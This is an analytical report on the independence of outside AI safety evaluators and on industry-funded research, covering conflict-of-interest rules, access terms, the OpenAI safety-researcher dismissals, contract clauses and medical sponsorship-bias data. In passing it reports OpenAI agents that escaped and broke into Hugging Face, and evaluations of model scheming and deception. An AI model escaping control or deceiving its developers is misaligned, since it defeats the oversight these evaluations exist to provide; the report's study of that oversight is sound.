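The letter's first condition allows a flat fee. If Orrery pays Reyes $200,000 whatever she finds, the payment meets that condition, but she may still want to be hired again. The fourth condition addresses this by requiring funding that continues after unfavorable findings, but the letter doesn't propose a source for it. The letter also lists lawsuits and lost funding as dangers but omits the easiest form of retaliation, which is to hire a different evaluator next time.

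Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, welcomed the companies' promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it warned that the promises "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, doubts that members of the AI Evaluator Forum are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". He suggests that, by METR's own test, a reasonable outsider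 might trust the results less.

The pattern of donations and job moves doesn't show that any donor changed a result. An investor who wanted only good news about AI would also probably not fund an organization that looks for dangerous behavior. The tobacco company behind the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World tied its money to a favored line of research, whereas Transluce refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control or puts subjects off limits. But Bak-Coleman's argument is about public trust as well as actual bias, so good intentions are not enough to rebut it. If nearly everyone who can test a model has friends, former colleagues or donors at the company, the public has few independent sources for a second opinion.

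People involved with the AI Evaluator Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1's 19 pages ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and he goes through the gaps he found.

AEF-1's checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what the checklist misses. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI and later helped Transluce evaluate an OpenAI model. A third was talking to Anthropic about a job while working on METR's assessment of the company, and the checklist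 answer on employment was still "No".

However, Bak-Coleman's third example comes from METR's own report, which disclosed the conflict even though the checklist question was too narrow to require it. That is some evidence that METR's reasonable-person test works, but readers should not have to rely on every evaluator being so forthcoming. Asking about the past four years and about current job talks would take almost no effort.

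A ban on former employees would have a much bigger downside, because few other people know how these companies train and monitor their models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so a developer's own terms may cover some of what AEF-1 leaves out.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars financial control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, whose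 expert panels let a member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that affect it.

Funding from a developer's competitor is also a concern, because it gives the evaluator a motive to be harsh rather than lenient. Transluce has a mild version of this conflict when it evaluates OpenAI, because Anthropic employees supplied more than five times as much of its 2025 revenue as OpenAI employees did. The Health Effects Institute benefited from its funders' opposing interests, but it did so by having each side pay about half.

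Bak-Coleman's strongest objection about money seems to be that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A wealthy investor in Anthropic who has never worked for an AI company would not appear in Transluce's percentages, and METR's ban covers employees, not shareholders. Both organizations could ask their largest donors about such stakes and publish the answers.

### Access as a means of influence

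Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He gives the example of a hypothetical evaluator who writes a favorable report partly because he fears the company will not invite him back. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the evaluators' position more bluntly: "We are their subordinate and depend on access to their APIs." An API is the connection through which outsiders send requests to a company's model.

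Outside evaluators can work without charging the developer a fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, to examine how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Transluce is taking no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides whether they get any further access they request.

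The two organizations also plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper" access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the second project. A harsh report might make OpenAI less generous, and Transluce would notice that risk even if OpenAI made no threat.

Transluce has some protection against interference from OpenAI. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI would face public criticism for refusing too much. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. These terms make interference during the pilot easier to see, but they don't oblige OpenAI to go ahead with the next project. An outsider who learned that the project had fallen through might never find out why.

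A company can also influence an evaluation through the access it gives. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to them and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

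Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months, the longest of these pilots whose length is public. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

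OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily started the program and picked credible partners, but he concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise.

Anthropic has given METR wider access, and the results so far suggest that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it. On November 5, 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed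 the company's early warning threshold.

Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

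METR had worked under weaker terms shortly before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. The veto may have done no harm in that case, but it would have let Anthropic block a less favorable review.

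METR is also unusually well placed to speak freely. It is well known, takes no company money, and has access to more than one developer, so Anthropic would attract a lot of attention if it dropped METR after an unwelcome report. A new evaluator with three employees and a single partner company would be much less free to criticize that company. Unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, companies will keep choosing which evaluators get it.

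### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them connected his dismissal to METR, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

METR had investigated the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before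 sharing them. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI gave a different account, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what each researcher had done.

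The two accounts are hard to compare without those details. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something confidential, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being too candid. The Associated Press report does not establish which happened. It also contains no evidence that OpenAI denied METR access because of METR's findings. METR had already published its report by then, and in November OpenAI chose METR as one of the four embedded assessors.

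The dismissals could still affect what evaluators learn. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their firing had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who knows of a problem now has to weigh telling METR against the risk of being fired, and OpenAI's public statements do little to clarify which disclosures could lead to dismissal. The list of approved employees in Apollo's pilot might reassure the people on it, who know in advance that they may talk, but it does less for an unlisted engineer who has noticed something the approved employees missed.

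## Which contract terms protect independence

The table gives the rule that governs each point of influence in six programs.

| Program | Choice of topics | Selection of projects | Conduct of the work | Publication | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | NSF and Amazon developed the program together | Amazon could not take part or observe | Amazon could require reports and meetings, but researchers could ignore its advice | Researchers had to publish all results promptly | Each funder managed its own award; Amazon's agreements are not public |
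| Semiconductor Research Corporation | Member companies list their needs | Members choose | Company engineers hold calls with researchers every four to eight weeks | Researchers send drafts 60 days ahead | Members decide every year |
| Health Effects Institute | Sponsors advise; committees set the final priorities | Sponsors have no role | A committee of scientists supervises | The institute publishes every study | Sponsors decide every five years |
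| Accelerating Medicines Partnership | NIH and companies write the plans together | NIH chooses | The NIH foundation manages the partnership | Partners agreed to share data and analyses | The first projects had money for three to five years |
| Innovative Health Initiative | The European Commission and industry each have half the votes | Open competition, but a call can require certain companies to take part | Companies work on the projects as partners | Information about results goes into an EU database | Each phase has needed a new EU law |
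| Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute publishes research questions | A board decides, but any funder can add its own scores | The institute's researchers monitor progress | Case by case; the grant agreement is not public | No promise of another round; funders' exit terms are not public |

The strictest rules cover project selection. NSF, NIH and the Health Effects Institute all keep companies from choosing projects. Most of the rules on topics and renewal describe funders' power and put few limits on it. A researcher's contract can add protection between selection and renewal, depending on its wording.

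### Bans on choosing projects

A ban on company funders choosing grant recipients stops a company from turning down a critic. The ban should cover reading and scoring proposals as well as voting on them, because a company that reads proposals learns who plans to test its products. The contract could say, "Company funders will not read, score or discuss proposals."

A company can get round the ban by acting earlier or later. The alcohol companies discussed their trial's design before the competition opened, and the football league objected after NIH had chosen a winner. A company can also influence who is in a position to take part. University researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study the two platforms during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a professor and the study's independent observer, said in an interview that the outside researchers all had existing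 ties to Social Science One, a group that had worked with the company before, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

### Publication review

A funder's right to review research before publication can protect a trade secret or an unpatented invention, but the funder can also use it to delay or block a paper.

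*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols of 647 clinical trials involving companies. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to review or disapprove papers. Only 39 left the researchers free to publish, and the other 24 referred to a separate document. Companies had a review or veto right in 92% of the agreements for trials they ran themselves, but in only 26% of those for trials that researchers ran with some company support.

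The 86% figure combines two very different rights. Kasenda and colleagues first counted vetoes separately, but merged the two categories partly because the wording was so ambiguous. If trained reviewers can't tell whether a company may block a paper, a researcher with an unwelcome result will have trouble proving that the company has no such right.

The ambiguity also matters when comparing this result with an earlier survey. As Kasenda and colleagues describe it, Mello and colleagues (2005) approached 122 US medical schools, and 107 took part. About 85% of those schools said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish the results, while the rest would allow it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a school could refuse every veto and still let every sponsor read drafts. Mello and colleagues also asked about policies, while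 Kasenda and colleagues read the documents for particular trials in other countries.

It is unclear how often companies used these rights. Researchers published 61% of the trials with a restrictive agreement and 72% of those without one, but the second group had only 39 trials, too few to show that the difference is real. The trials are also old, and practice may have improved since.

A time limit makes a review clause much less dangerous. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that most research universities in the United States and Canada have policies that limit publication delays, usually to less than six months, and allow them only to protect confidential information or prepare patents. It also cites an older survey of more than 2,000 life scientists, in which a fifth had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% had done so to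 slow the spread of undesired results. That is about one in 18 of all respondents, including scientists who held back their own results without a sponsor asking.

A review clause could read, "The sponsor has 30 days to identify its own confidential information." It should add that the researcher may publish if the sponsor doesn't reply, and that the sponsor can't ask for any changes beyond removing that information.

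A company can get around even this clause by having an employee co-author the paper. UIDP, which publishes guidance on contracts between universities and companies, notes that a company may want approval rights over papers its employees help write, which could give it a veto it would not otherwise have under the contract. Kasenda and colleagues found an industry co-author on two-thirds of the published trials, including 14 of the 37 papers whose authors had described their publication rights as unrestricted. A contract could deal with this by letting the employee withdraw their name but not the paper.

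Government funders need the same limits. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed trial authors in fields such as smoking, diet and alcohol. Of the 98 who answered the questions on suppression, 18 reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress or alter their findings, such as a request to delay them until after an election. The rate was 28% for trials funded by ordinary government agencies and 19% for those funded by dedicated government research agencies. No author with industry or charity funding reported an attempt.

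These figures don't show that companies behave better than governments. McCrabb and colleagues found the researchers they surveyed through published trials, so they would have missed any trial that a funder had kept entirely unpublished, and the differences between types of funder could be due to chance. But the survey shows that a publication clause should bind every funder. In the Alignment Project, a clause that bound only the companies would leave out the government institute that runs the program.

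### Early termination

A sponsor that can't block a paper may still be able to stop the study. Popular Science's *Coca-Cola funds health research—and can kill the studies it doesn’t like* describes research by Steele and colleagues (2019), who obtained Coca-Cola's contracts through freedom of information requests. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, whose co-director co-wrote the paper, sent 129 requests to public bodies in five countries. The 87,013 pages it received contained just five research agreements, all with institutions in the United States and Canada.

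The agreements generally let Coca-Cola comment on drafts but not reject the researchers' findings. One with a foundation at the University of South Carolina let Coca-Cola delay publication by up to 120 days to protect patents or proprietary information. But Coca-Cola could end that agreement on 15 days' notice, without giving a reason. Under another agreement, for a study of what people drink while exercising in the heat, researchers in Louisiana would have had to hand over all the company's data and their unfinished work if Coca-Cola ended the study early. A company that could both end a study without a reason and take the unfinished work could stop the study as soon as the results started to look bad, before anyone had written a paper.

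Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had done this. The company replied, as quoted by the BMJ (2019), that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding depend on the outcome. That may well be true of its publication clauses, but it doesn't address the concern about termination. Coca-Cola had dropped at least one program at South Carolina, where a researcher wrote that the company had not been in touch for several months. Nothing suggests that it dropped the program because of the results, but the researcher apparently didn't know the reason.

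Contracts could limit the sponsor's grounds for termination to misconduct or failure to do the work. If a contract is terminated, the researcher should keep the data, the right to publish what she has found so far, and enough money to pay students until they can find other support. The easiest way for a sponsor to avoid these terms is to write one-year contracts and let them expire.

Some termination clauses leave a researcher vulnerable even though they aren't aimed at her findings. UK AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that it would end the funding agreement if the researcher moved to another university. This is understandable because the agreement is with the university, but a grantee who changes jobs has to rely on the funders' goodwill to continue the project.

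### Ownership of methods and control of data

The owner of a method can decide who else may use it. If Orrery owned the test that Ana Reyes developed, it could stop anyone from running it on Orrery's next bookkeeping agent. The researcher at South Carolina had a similar worry after Coca-Cola dropped the program, and asked colleagues to find out whether the university could keep the intellectual property.

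The fairness program required open licenses for code. NSF barred its researchers from including other people's code, or earlier inventions, that would have restricted the software's release, unless both funders agreed in advance. Without this rule, a team could have published code that depended on a component nobody else was allowed to use.

Some contracts give ownership to the sponsor and a license to the university. Model language from the National Academies limits such a license to "internal non-commercial purposes". Reyes could repeat her test under that license, but she probably couldn't give it to a regulator. For research that evaluates products, a better clause would be: "The university owns its test methods and may share them with anyone."

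Owning a method is of little use to researchers who can't get the data. Duke Health describes a survey of medical schools, published in 2002, in which the median school reported that 1% of its agreements guaranteed a multicenter trial's authors independent access to all the data. The figure was 50% for institutions that coordinated such trials. Most agreements gave researchers the data from their own site, but a doctor who treated 30 of a trial's 3,000 patients can't check the company's analysis with data from those 30 alone.

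A dispute over an AIDS vaccine shows why researchers need both publication rights and data. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested the vaccine, Remune, for Immune Response and found that it did not work. They refused to let the company add its own statistical analyses to their paper, so the company withheld some of the data. They published anyway, and in September 2000 the company brought a $7 million legal action against the university. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. The publication clause seems to have helped the researchers in court, but it did not get them the missing data.

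Meta's election project had the same weakness, although its other terms were strong. The journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported when it began that the outside researchers took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish. They also controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. But they could not get the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

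They therefore depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom on Facebook, which is important for understanding how information spreads, and Meta refused. After the team's paper was accepted, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team was already working with a different kind of it. Michael Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

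A data clause could read, "The researcher receives all study data and keeps it after termination." In another guide, UIDP expects universities to require the right to share research data with outsiders so that they can check published results. An AI developer will rarely hand over a copy of its model, so the closest equivalent is to keep the tested version available to the researcher and anyone checking the work for a fixed time after publication. Otherwise, Orrery could retire the version that hid its errors, and nobody could repeat Reyes's test.

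### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

Companies reasonably expect researchers to protect their secrets, but they can define a secret broadly. In the South Carolina agreement, confidential information included Coca-Cola's marketing and public relations plans, whether the company disclosed them in writing or in conversation. A researcher who heard something in a meeting would have to remember later that it was confidential.

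A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even if the criticism is accurate. Other terms can have much the same effect. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have given the company the right to "approve (or reject)" any communication that discussed the grant or otherwise mentioned the company's name. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant. After negotiation, Coca-Cola agreed that the two sides would instead consult each other in good faith.

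This is encouraging because it shows that a company may give up a bad clause if someone objects. But Sievenpiper had an ongoing relationship with Coca-Cola, and a first-time applicant might not dare to ask. The Alignment Project's terms are typically not negotiable, so the institute has more responsibility to get them right.

A contract could deal with both problems by stating that research results and opinions about them are never confidential. It should also require the company to label its secrets in writing when it shares them. The company could still label everything secret, so the researcher needs a way to appeal a label to someone other than the company.

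### Disclosure

Disclosure can help readers judge a result, though it doesn't prevent influence. Most papers disclose too little to help. In the trials Kasenda and colleagues studied, 240 published papers came from protocols that gave a company review or veto rights. Of these, 177 did not mention the agreement, 45 described it accurately, and 18 suggested that there were no constraints.

A company's own records can also be incomplete. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, compared the company's published lists of the researchers it had funded with their journal articles. They found 471 authors who had declared Coca-Cola funding but were not on any list. Another 38 researchers were on the lists but had not declared the funding or any conflict of interest in the articles the team found.

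NSF required grantees in the fairness program to acknowledge both funders in their papers. Readers can see from this that Amazon paid, but not whether Amazon could have cancelled the project. Even when a paper describes the terms, the description can be misleading. Papers from the South Carolina project described the company's money as an "unrestricted research grant", but the university official in charge of research contracts wrote in an e-mail that the studies were not unrestricted.

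Steele and colleagues therefore proposed that journals publish the contract alongside the paper, as Times Higher Education reported in *Academics ‘should upload research contracts alongside papers’*. This would cost very little, and companies might write more careful clauses if they expected critics to read them. The clause allowing publication could be as short as "Either party may publish this agreement." Companies could still move sensitive terms into a side letter, so the rule would have to cover every agreement about the study.

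Publishing contracts would still not reveal influence that nobody wrote down. *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* describes the safeguards in a large study funded by Coca-Cola, including an external advisory board and quarterly reports to the company that focused on practical progress, such as recruitment. The study's leaders said Coca-Cola's only role in the design had been to require that the study be global. Yet Steele and colleagues cite earlier research on e-mails between the company and the study's leaders as evidence that researchers try to please a funder even when no clause requires it.

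### Is a selection ban the key protection?

Companies that help fund research and their government partners tend to emphasize that the companies do not choose the projects. There is a good case for treating this as the main protection. A rule barring companies from choosing projects is easy to write and fairly easy to check, and it protects individual critics, who are the easiest people to exclude. It also worked in the football case, where Robert Stern's team got its grant despite the league's objections. The choice of topics matters less if researchers can adapt their proposals, as Reyes did when she rewrote hers to propose a new method.

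However, the ban on companies selecting projects did not prevent the main harm in either NIH case. Members of the Semiconductor Research Corporation do select projects, and there is little sign that this has biased the results. A ban is therefore not enough when a company fears what the research might find, and it may be unnecessary otherwise.

Meta's project shows how much a company can influence research topics without a vote on proposals or a right to approve papers. Meta refused to let the outside researchers invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization, and limited them to simpler changes, such as showing posts in chronological order. Meta also guided the order in which the outside researchers wrote the planned papers. The first four reported experiments that Meta's researchers had expected to show the smallest effects, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was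 not to blame for political polarization.

One innocent explanation for the order is that those experiments were the quickest to analyze. The outside researchers also agreed to that order. Michael Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it. In a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where he teaches, he wrote that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

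Better grant contracts would do little to protect independence in topic selection or renewal. Researchers sign these contracts after the funders have chosen the topics, and renewal is a decision about a future contract. Protections for both have to be in the agreement between the funders, which researchers usually don't sign and often can't see.

That agreement could require a committee without company employees to approve the final call for proposals and to publish any changes that companies had requested. It could also require each funder to pay its full contribution before the first call opens, which would have prevented the football league from holding back half its gift. A notice period would help with later rounds. Sematech's members had to give two years' notice before leaving, which is long enough for most doctoral students to finish or find other funding.

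Limiting how much a researcher loses when one funder leaves is more practical than trying to make a company pay forever, which no clause can do. Coca-Cola adopted a rule of this kind in 2016, when it said it would no longer pay more than half the cost of any health research project. Trying to guarantee permanent funding would also be a mistake, because a program that never had to persuade its funders could drift into work that nobody uses. Greenbaum argued that renewing the Health Effects Institute's plan and funding every five years was a chance to refocus its research.

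## How often funded research criticizes the funder's products

For joint funding, the closest thing to a count of unwelcome findings comes from medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials and recorded whether each company-funded one favored the company's treatment. Of the trials funded entirely by companies, 8% did not favor the company's treatment, compared with 20% of those funded jointly by companies and other funders.

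The evidence on AI is less direct. Award lists from the fairness program run by NSF and Amazon show what researchers planned to study, and studies of the technology industry have counted researchers' ties to companies and the topics they work on. Neither shows how often findings were unfavorable to the funder.

### What the fairness program's grantees set out to study

The announcements of the program's second and third rounds describe 24 of its 34 projects. NSF described each of the 11 projects from 2021 in one sentence, while Amazon Science published a full abstract for each of the 13 from 2022. The table sorts the 24 projects by how closely their descriptions relate to Amazon's products.

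| What the description covers | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an Amazon product as something to study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concerns a kind of system Amazon sells | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Borderline | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Three of the six projects in the second row are about computer vision, including one on face recognition, and the other three are about speech, translation or other language technology. One of the language projects, at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to address the differences in dialect and vocabulary that cause problems for smart speakers, according to CMKL's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021). The two borderline projects involve predicting online purchases and making advertising auctions and prices fairer. Amazon predicts purchases, runs advertising auctions and sets prices, but whether it sells these as AI systems is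 debatable.

A quarter of the projects clearly dealt with technology that Amazon sells, and the program did not keep researchers away from it. The NSF call for proposals listed face recognition, speech and language as examples of systems that needed more research. But most of the six teams planned to improve such systems. The face recognition team wanted to work out how much usefulness a system must lose to be fair, then design one close to that limit. The translation team wanted to help people notice when a translation is wrong. The University of Illinois speech project comes closest to an evaluation, because anyone could run its black-box tests on Alexa without Amazon's help.

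The zero in the first row is weak evidence that the funded projects avoid Amazon's products. None of the 24 descriptions mentions another company's product either, probably because grant summaries tend to describe general problems. The group is also small. If one in 20 fairness projects normally named an Amazon product, a group of 24 would still include no such project about 29% of the time.

Published papers are better evidence than project plans of whether funded research criticizes the funder's products. NSF's public database lists seven papers from the 2021 project on crowd audits, in which ordinary users look for bias together. In one, researchers interviewed 20 YouTube creators, who thought the site's algorithm had wrongly cut off advertising money from videos about disadvantaged groups. In another, 2,197 people judged image search results, some of which earlier research had identified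 as biased. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), which credits the NSF and Amazon program for its funding, reports that companies struggle to recruit users as auditors and to act on what they find. None of the seven abstracts mentions an Amazon product by name. This count excludes papers from the other 23 projects, so one of those teams may have reported a fault in Alexa that its project summary didn't hint at.

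The count also leaves out the ten projects from the first round, which NSF described only by example, such as racial disparities in health care and the fair distribution of food. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* describes a study that asked people what would make an algorithm for bail decisions fair. Respondents slightly preferred equal rates of false positives (people kept in jail unnecessarily) across racial groups to equal accuracy. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that had already been criticized, prioritized equal accuracy instead. Researchers in the program therefore produced results that were awkward for particular products, but the products in these examples, YouTube and COMPAS, belong to companies other than Amazon. Two examples are far too few to show that anyone was avoiding Amazon.

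Brookings found no reason to think the program had lost its independence, and none of the grantees it contacted had concerns about how NSF chose projects. Brookings disclosed that it receives donations from both NSF and Amazon.

Criticism of Amazon's face recognition came from outside the program. In January 2019, Inioluwa Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of commercial face analysis products, including Amazon's, that examined the effects of publicly naming products with biased results. The joint program cannot have paid for the audit, because NSF and Amazon announced the program two months later. In testimony to Congress that June, Buolamwini (2019) cited the audit and a 2018 study of bias in gender classification systems. The crowd-audit team later cited the 2018 study, so Amazon-funded researchers were at least building on this line of criticism.

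Raji and Buolamwini's audit depended on naming products. The joint program required a computational innovation, which could have discouraged similar audits even if every reviewer had wanted to fund one.

### Relative risk and the evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring sponsorship bias, the tendency of company-funded studies to favor the company. They often report it as a relative risk, as in the figures from Siena and colleagues. A relative risk is the probability of a result in one group divided by its probability in another.

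| Who paid | Favored the company's treatment | Did not | Total | Share favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 279 | 24 | 303 | 92.1% |
| Companies and other funders | 85 | 21 | 106 | 80.2% |

Trials funded only by companies were 15% more likely to favor the company, a relative risk of 1.15 (92.1% divided by 80.2%). Siena and colleagues instead report an odds ratio of 2.9. The odds are the number of favorable trials divided by the number of unfavorable ones, which is 279 to 24, or 11.6, in the first row and 85 to 21, or 4.0, in the second. Dividing 11.6 by 4.0 gives 2.9. This ratio does not mean that the company-funded trials were almost three times as likely to be favorable.

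When most results are favorable, the relative risk of a favorable result can't be very large, because no group's share can exceed 100%. Comparing the shares of unfavorable results is more useful to a reader interested in those. Trials with shared funding had unfavorable results two and a half times as often as the others, at 19.8% compared with 7.9%.

This doesn't prove that sharing the cost made the trials more honest. The other funders could be charities as well as governments, and companies may share the cost of trials that they expect to fail. COVID-19 treatments also did worse than others, and they made up 23% of the trials with shared funding but only 8% of the company-only trials. That explains less than two points of the 12-point gap. The sample consists of famous trials, and trials that show a treatment working are probably more likely to become famous.

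Siena and colleagues counted a trial as favorable if the conclusion in its abstract supported the treatment, even if only for a subgroup of patients. Of the 303 trials funded by companies alone, 92% shared their full protocols, compared with 72% of the other 297, so outsiders could usually see what a company had planned to do. But only one of the 303 had made available the raw data needed to repeat the analysis, compared with 15 of the others.

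The best-known evidence on company sponsorship more generally is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The two groups showed no apparent difference in how they reported harms.

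Company-sponsored studies were also about 17% less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results, though only six papers had measured this. So some of the bias seems to enter when researchers write up a study. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the overall evidence "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

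### How honest data can favor a sponsor

Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias in a trial could not explain the difference. Those checks include whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A trial can pass all of them even if the company chose a question whose answer was likely to favor its product.

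Suppose a new painkiller helps 60 patients in 100, an older and cheaper one also helps 60, and a placebo helps 40. The company that makes the new drug will report a clear success if it tests it against the placebo, while a health service that tests it against the older drug will report that it is no better. Both trials are accurate, but a count of favorable results would include only the company's.

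*Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) describes a survey of trials in three major medical journals. Company-funded trials more often had positive results, but they also more often used a placebo for comparison and measured a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. However, they were more likely to have results in a public registry and to be blinded, meaning that patients or researchers didn't know who got which treatment.

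That article argues against marking a study down just because a company paid for it. I think it and Lundh and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to disagree. A well-run trial against a placebo deserves a good score for how it answers its own question. It misleads only when a doctor uses it to choose between two drugs, or when a reviewer adds up 50 such trials and concludes that new drugs are usually better.

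The choice of topics can have the same effect. If a company tries 20 drugs in small studies and pays for large trials of the five that do best, most of the large trials may well succeed, while a public agency that tests old drugs on new diseases will have more failures. Comparing the two would show a relative risk above 1 even if every trial were well designed. In this case the company's selection is useful, because it spares patients from trials of drugs that probably don't work.

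One way to separate these effects is to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. The COMFIT database does this by collecting meta-analyses, which combine the trials on a single question, and recording who funded each of the almost 5,000 trials. In preliminary results reported by the Peer Review Congress, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.90. By the usual convention, this means that if independent trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80 for a bad outcome, such as death, commercially funded trials would give about 0.72, making the treatment look somewhat better. The uncertainty range, 0.84 to 0.96, is entirely below 1, the value that would mean no difference.

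This suggests some bias remains after accounting for topics, though companies can still choose doses and types of patient within a single question. The figure comes from about a fifth of the meta-analyses, and 35% of the trials did not report their funding. COMFIT also groups trials with shared funding with those that companies funded alone, so it can't show whether a public partner helps.

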